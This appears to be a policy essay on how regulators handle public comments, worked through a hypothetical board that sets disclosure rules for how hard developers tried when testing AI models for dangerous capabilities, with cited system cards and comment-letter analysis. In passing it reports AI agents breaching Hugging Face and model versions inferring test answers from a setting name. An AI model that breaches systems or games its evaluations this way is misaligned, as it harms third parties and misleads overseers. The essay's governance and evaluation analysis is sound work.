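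This advice predates cheap AI writing tools. Software that looks for repeated text will not group 20,000 letters that make the same argument in different words. An agency would have to group them by argument instead, which AI can help with if somebody checks its work. AI may also produce long technical letters that look like expert evidence, and these are a greater nuisance because staff have to read each one before they can dismiss it. But AI also makes it much cheaper for a small charity to write an honest letter. ACUS returned to the subject in October 2026, when it asked for public views on how agencies should process comments.

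### What identity checks cost

Requiring commenters to prove who they are would make the record more one-sided. A developer would easily meet the requirement, but a user with little to gain from commenting might well give up.

Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee who knows that a company's test results are misleading may comment only if the company cannot find out. Others lack the right documents, live abroad or do not want a government agency to store their details. Puzzles meant to block automated comments can shut out people with poor eyesight, and they do not stop a contractor from paying people to type comments.

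Checking names and addresses against a list of real ones would have missed many of the fake comments from 2017, because they used real names and addresses. A confirmation email catches more of these, but only if the email address belongs to the person named and not to whoever submitted the comment.

How much a commenter's name matters depends on what the regulator uses it for. A name adds little to an argument that anyone can test, as with investors' private comments to FASB. If a letter reports private facts, such as a hospital's experience, the regulator can check in confidence that the source is real. When a campaign claims thousands of supporters, staff can contact a random sample, as the South Coast district tried to do, and report how many confirmed, denied or did not answer. They should do this before the vote so the answers can affect it.

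## A worked consultation on one AI safety disclosure

When a model does badly on a test of a dangerous ability, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out its best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. The model may have had one attempt, no tools and a filter that blocked half its answers.

Suppose a seven-member board sets standards for AI safety reports and is considering one new requirement. For each dangerous-capability test, a developer would have to state what tools the model had, how many attempts it made, how much computing it used and whether its safeguards were on or off. The board, its calendar and the letters it receives are invented, but the developers' reports are real.

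McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have already made a similar proposal in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Three of the criteria concern elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and which methods and resource limits the testers used. The paper cites research in which a single improvement, such as better tools, raised a model's score enough to rival a much larger model. McCaslin and colleagues took advice from 23 experts chosen for their experience, which is sensible for a proposal but a narrow basis for a compulsory rule.

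### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, begins its results on dangerous capabilities with a general statement. OpenAI tried various methods of elicitation, and a model might do better with more effort than the testers made. The detail given for each test varies a good deal:

| Item | Biology test of 60 questions | Attack on a web browser |
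|---|---|---|
| Tools | Not stated with the test | Web access, source code, debuggers and up to 64 helper agents |
| Attempts | Not stated with the test | Not stated with the test |
| Computing | Not stated with the test | 29 hours to a first success, then 12 more against the official release |
| Safeguards | Two scores, with and without an adjustment for refusals | Not stated with the test |

The biology test covers practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63.33%, against a threshold of 80%. But its safety training led it to refuse some questions and answer others only in part. When OpenAI counted these as correct, the score rose to 54, or 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the same model on other questions, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If it left out only the 16 questions that make up the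 difference, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%. A reader who saw only the first figure would think Astra was well below the threshold.

Even "safeguards on or off" is harder to answer than it sounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved users, and each section states which one was tested. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. A separate "helpful-only" version has none. Anthropic again offered two configurations in the next release, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

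Removing safeguards also does not always raise the score. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 in its ordinary form and 0.35 in a helpful-only version.

Outsiders who run their own tests can be misled too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, the model refused some prompts and a weaker model answered others in its place. Some of their scores may therefore partly reflect the weaker model's answers.

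Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise from Anthropic's November card in which teams had 16 hours to work with the model. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools rather than to the model's ability. That information is useful to readers because it suggests that the same model might do better with better software. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have crossed its danger threshold. The invented requirement would not fix that, since a developer could describe its effort fully without stating the threshold.

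### Whose needs come first

The board has to choose its primary users before it drafts anything, because the obvious candidates want different things:

- A regulator wants to know whether to intervene.
- A business customer cares mostly about the version it will actually use, with the safeguards on.
- An insurer wants figures it can compare across developers when it sets a price.
- An outside researcher wants enough detail to judge the test and perhaps repeat it.
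- Members of the public would suffer if a test missed something, but few of them will ever read about token limits (caps on how much text a model may read and write).

The IASB writes for investors and lenders partly because many of them cannot make a company give them information directly. The board can use the same reasoning to choose the intended readers of an AI safety disclosure. A regulator with legal powers can demand the test records, and a large customer or an insurer can refuse to sign a contract without them. Researchers and the public can do neither, and the public mostly depends on researchers to interpret the results. So the board chooses outside researchers who assess risks to the public, including those at charities and those who advise journalists. It can then decide whether the rule should require a piece of information by asking whether it would change a competent outsider's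 view of whether the test result supports the developer's conclusion.

However, researchers have no public mandate and cannot stop a release, so a disclosure that they admire but no official uses may change nothing. This is not a serious problem, because a regulator deciding whether to trust a low score needs much the same facts about the test as a researcher does. The choice matters more for customers, who would have preferred a simple rating and will not get one.

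### Ten months from request to vote

| Weeks | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Agenda request | Anyone may name a gap in a published safety report; the board votes in public on whether to act |
| 6–10 | Options paper | Five pages, open to comment by letter or questionnaire |
| 11–14 | Drafting | Staff write the form and the reasons for it |
| 15–24 | Draft | The text is open for comment for 70 days |
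| 15–20 | Field test | Developers fill in the form and outsiders try to use it; staff publish the results in week 21 |
| 25–27 | Reply round | Writers may answer each other but may not add new evidence |
| 28–34 | Reasoned response | The board debates in public, then publishes a revised text and its answers |
| 35–40 | Second comment round, if needed | Comments cover the changes only |
| 44 | Vote | Four of seven members must agree |

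The board asks anyone who writes an agenda request to name a report and a judgement they could not make from it. A researcher can do this in a paragraph.

The options paper offers three choices: a free-form description of the testers' effort, a fixed form, or a certificate from an independent tester that the effort was adequate. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, argues that without defined fields, a developer writes the report and also decides what to leave out, which is a good reason to prefer the form. The board chooses a form with fields for tools, attempts, computing and safeguards.

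For the field test, the board picks four past tests from each of five developers, so that the developers cannot submit only their best work. The developers fill in a form for each of the 20 tests and log their hours. Twelve outside reviewers then compare pairs of tests and judge in which one the testers tried harder. Six reviewers have the forms and six have only the published reports. Two experts, who are bound to secrecy and have seen the full records, supply the correct answers. In a simpler test, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two real reports against a late draft of their standard, and then clarified its wording.

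Suppose the reviewers with forms are right in 45 of 60 comparisons and those without forms in 33. The form helps, though with so few reviewers the size of the benefit is uncertain. The form's computing field works worst because three developers answered in tokens, one in hours and one in dollars. Staff can correct the field before the board votes.

The 70-day comment period is much shorter than the IASB's usual 120 days. Small organisations get several chances to comment, two of them on short documents, and the board can pay groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. But a charity with one technical employee may still find it harder to meet four deadlines in ten months than one deadline after a longer comment period.

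### Sixty letters from 35 interests

The draft attracts 60 letters. The board asks all writers who has given them substantial support in the past three years, and uses the answers to group the letters:

| Writers | Letters | Independent interests |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers and their subsidiaries | 12 | 5 |
| Trade bodies funded mainly by those developers | 18 | 0 |
| Outside researchers | 9 | 9 |
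| Business customers | 7 | 7 |
| Civil society groups | 6 | 6 |
| Insurers | 3 | 3 |
| Public bodies | 3 | 3 |
| Individuals | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 35 |

Developers and their trade bodies sent half the letters but represent 5 of the 35 independent interests, or 14%. That share depends on the answers about funding, and if four of the nine researchers turned out to depend on developers' grants, it would be 5 of 31, or 16%. A trade body may also have hundreds of small members who pay little and disagree with the large ones, and counting it as zero ignores them. The board can reduce this problem by counting a trade body as an independent interest if it shows that its smaller members approved the letter separately.

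These percentages are meant to stop anyone from reporting that "half of respondents" opposed the rule. The board doesn't base its decision on them, because five developers can be right and 30 other people wrong. To decide, it sorts the letters by argument. Most letters make more than one argument, so the numbers below overlap.

| Argument | Letters | Interests | The board's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
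| Exact computing figures would reveal trade secrets | 26 | 5 | Accepts in part: token counts in ranges, hours and helper agents in full |
| Describing how testers got round safeguards would help attackers | 24 | 7 | Accepts: the public form gives the type of method and the hours spent |
| The form would cost each developer $2 million a year | 18 | 4 | Rejects on present evidence and asks for a breakdown |
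| Developers will run fewer tests if they must report on each one | 15 | 4 | Keeps the rule, but developers must name any test they drop and say why |
| The rule should set a minimum level of effort | 11 | 11 | Rejects as a separate project; adds it to the next agenda request |
| Customers will not understand the form | 9 | 9 | Accepts in part: one plain sentence on what the result does and does not show |
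| Readers need to know how the developer scored refusals | 4 | 4 | Accepts: the number of refusals and the scoring method |
| "On or off" does not describe safeguards | 3 | 3 | Accepts: a separate entry for each safeguard |

One developer and two researchers complained about "on or off", and their complaint improves the form more than the 26 letters about trade secrets do. A board that prioritized issues by the number of letters might not have addressed it.

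The argument that the form would lead to fewer tests is hard to answer, because a developer can avoid the form by not running the test. Naming dropped tests makes this visible and takes little work. OpenAI already does it in the Astra card, which retires two biology tests and explains what was wrong with them. In one, some versions of the model had inferred a fact about the answers from the name of a setting in the test software.

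The board's answer on trade secrets shows what a reasoned response should contain. In the reply round, a researcher notes that OpenAI has published the hours and the maximum number of helper agents for its browser test. In its response, the board accepts the developers' concern about exact token counts, which might help a rival estimate how a model works. It rejects their concern about hours and agents because a leading developer has already disclosed both. The board names the letters that raised the point and shows the new wording beside the old.

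The board also opens a second comment round, because the researchers who liked the draft's exact figures had not written in to defend them. Once they see the ranges, several object that a range from one million to ten million tokens hides too much. The board narrows the ranges and passes the rule by five votes to two, and both dissenters publish their reasons.

Sorting letters by argument gives the staff a lot of power, since they decide which letters make the same point and could merge a strong version of an argument into a weak one. With only 60 letters, they can publish their list of arguments in the first days of the reply round and let the letter writers correct it, but this check would work much less well with 20,000.

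### Details too dangerous or sensitive to publish

The final form will sometimes leave out information. Anthropic (2025) said it cut passages from a pilot risk report because they would directly help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, an outside evaluation group, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.

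METR (2026) later reviewed part of another Anthropic report and published both its original and updated reviews, explaining how they differed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version and tried to mark where unpublished evidence affected its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later, in August, also had passages removed. It lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to Anthropic's policy.

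These were arrangements between a developer and a reviewer. For a compulsory form, the board adds three rules:

1. The public version shows where something is missing, which of the two reasons applies and when the developer will reconsider the cut.
2. A regulator holds the complete version, as Khan recommends, so that someone can check whether the public version leaves out too much.
3. A reviewer appointed by the regulator settles disputes about cuts.

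The date in the first rule matters because some reasons for secrecy are temporary. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because their makers might still have been fixing them. That reason no longer applies once users have installed the fixes.

The same reviewer can check secret evidence cited in comment letters. If a developer says that unpublished test results show the rule is dangerous, the reviewer reads them and publishes a short opinion on whether they support the claim. Results that a developer refuses to show the reviewer don't count as evidence.

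However, the regulator would then hold descriptions of how testers defeated the safeguards of five leading models, which spies and criminals would want. Kolt and colleagues say that government recipients need strong information security, technical skill, the resources and authority to act, and independence, and few offices have all four. They suggest sending different information to different agencies, such as cyber details to a cybersecurity agency, which would limit the damage from any one theft. The most dangerous records could also stay with the developer, where the reviewer can inspect them.

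This means the public has to trust a reviewer it cannot check, who may have worked for a developer or hope to work for one. McCaslin and colleagues accept a published statement from an independent body in place of sensitive details, which is probably the best available compromise. But a statement that the testers' effort was "adequate" is of little use unless the reviewer also explains what would have been inadequate.

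### When only developers know the cost

Four developers say that the form would cost each of them $2 million a year. Nobody else has their accounts, but the board has other evidence. In the field test, the developers spent an average of six hours on each form. A developer that releases two models a year and runs 40 tests on each would fill in 80 forms. At $250 an hour:

80 forms × 6 hours × $250 = $120,000 a year

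McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. The board can also ask outside testing organisations such as SecureBio and the security company Irregular. Both tested Astra, so they know how long such work takes to write up, but they may not want to contradict a company whose models they need access to.

The board then asks the four developers to divide the $2 million into staff time, computing, legal review and delay. Suppose $1.5 million of it is the cost of repeating tests with safeguards off. The rule requires no extra tests, so the board can leave that amount out. A developer could fairly answer that a form showing "safeguards on" for every test would look bad, so in practice it would have to run the extra tests. In that case the rule would impose a real cost, but it would also have a real benefit, because readers would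 get results they now lack.

Delay is a more serious objection. If the form held up a leading model for a week, the lost sales could far exceed the cost of the paperwork, and only the developer would know whether the form had caused the delay. The field test cannot measure such a delay because it used models already on sale. The board could let developers file some fields 30 days after release, but people would then be using the model before anyone outside the company could judge the tests. The board can also ask the same developers for the same breakdown a year later, though it won't be able to tell whether a developer that overestimated did so by mistake or for tactical reasons.

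### Changes that cannot wait ten months

Eight months after the rule takes effect, developers start testing models with 500 helper agents working at once. One "attempt" now contains hundreds of parallel tries, but a developer can still truthfully write "1" in the field for attempts. The ordinary procedure would take too long to close this gap.

The board has an urgent route for such cases. A committee outside the board must first agree that the matter is urgent. The proposed change is then open for comment for 14 days, and six of the seven board members must vote for it. The change lapses after 12 months unless the board confirms it through the ordinary procedure, which can be completed in that time. In this case, the board uses the urgent route to add a line for the number of agents working in parallel.

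Disclosures that turn out to help attackers need a faster process. The chair may immediately move a field from the public form to the regulator's version for up to 30 days, and the reviewer must say within a week whether the danger is real. Developers will be tempted to call any field they dislike dangerous, but they gain little by it because the regulator still receives the information and the field returns to the public form unless the board votes otherwise.

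The 14-day limit is the weak point, because the board may hear almost entirely from the companies an urgent change affects. Boards also make some of their worst decisions under pressure, as the IASB arguably did in 2008 when it gave in to European governments over fair value. The board can telephone a standing panel of researchers during the two weeks, and because the rule expires, it must hear everyone else later. But by then developers will have built the temporary rule into their systems, and board members will be reluctant to change it again.

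### A review after a year or an incident

The board will review the rule 12 months after it takes effect, when it should have about ten reports to read. Some events will bring the review forward:

- An outside tester gets a much higher score than the developer did on the same test.
- A released model shows a dangerous ability that the developer's tests had missed.
- A model causes an incident or a near miss, including during testing or inside the company.

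The last of these has to be wider than the law's definition of a reportable incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, reports that Californian officials considered the breach below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. The brief recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. If the board had tied its review to California's threshold, the breach would not have triggered a review, even though it was one of the year's best-known failures.

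A list this broad could keep the board permanently busy with whatever is in the news, and many incidents will have nothing to do with how hard testers tried. So the board first holds a public meeting within 30 days of an event to consider only whether the completed forms hid something that would have warned a careful reader. If they did not, the board gives its reasons and waits for the scheduled review.

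The board needs the original test records to answer that question, but a developer may have deleted them. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. The board therefore requires developers to keep the logs behind each form for two years, which will add a storage cost that none of the 60 letters mentioned.
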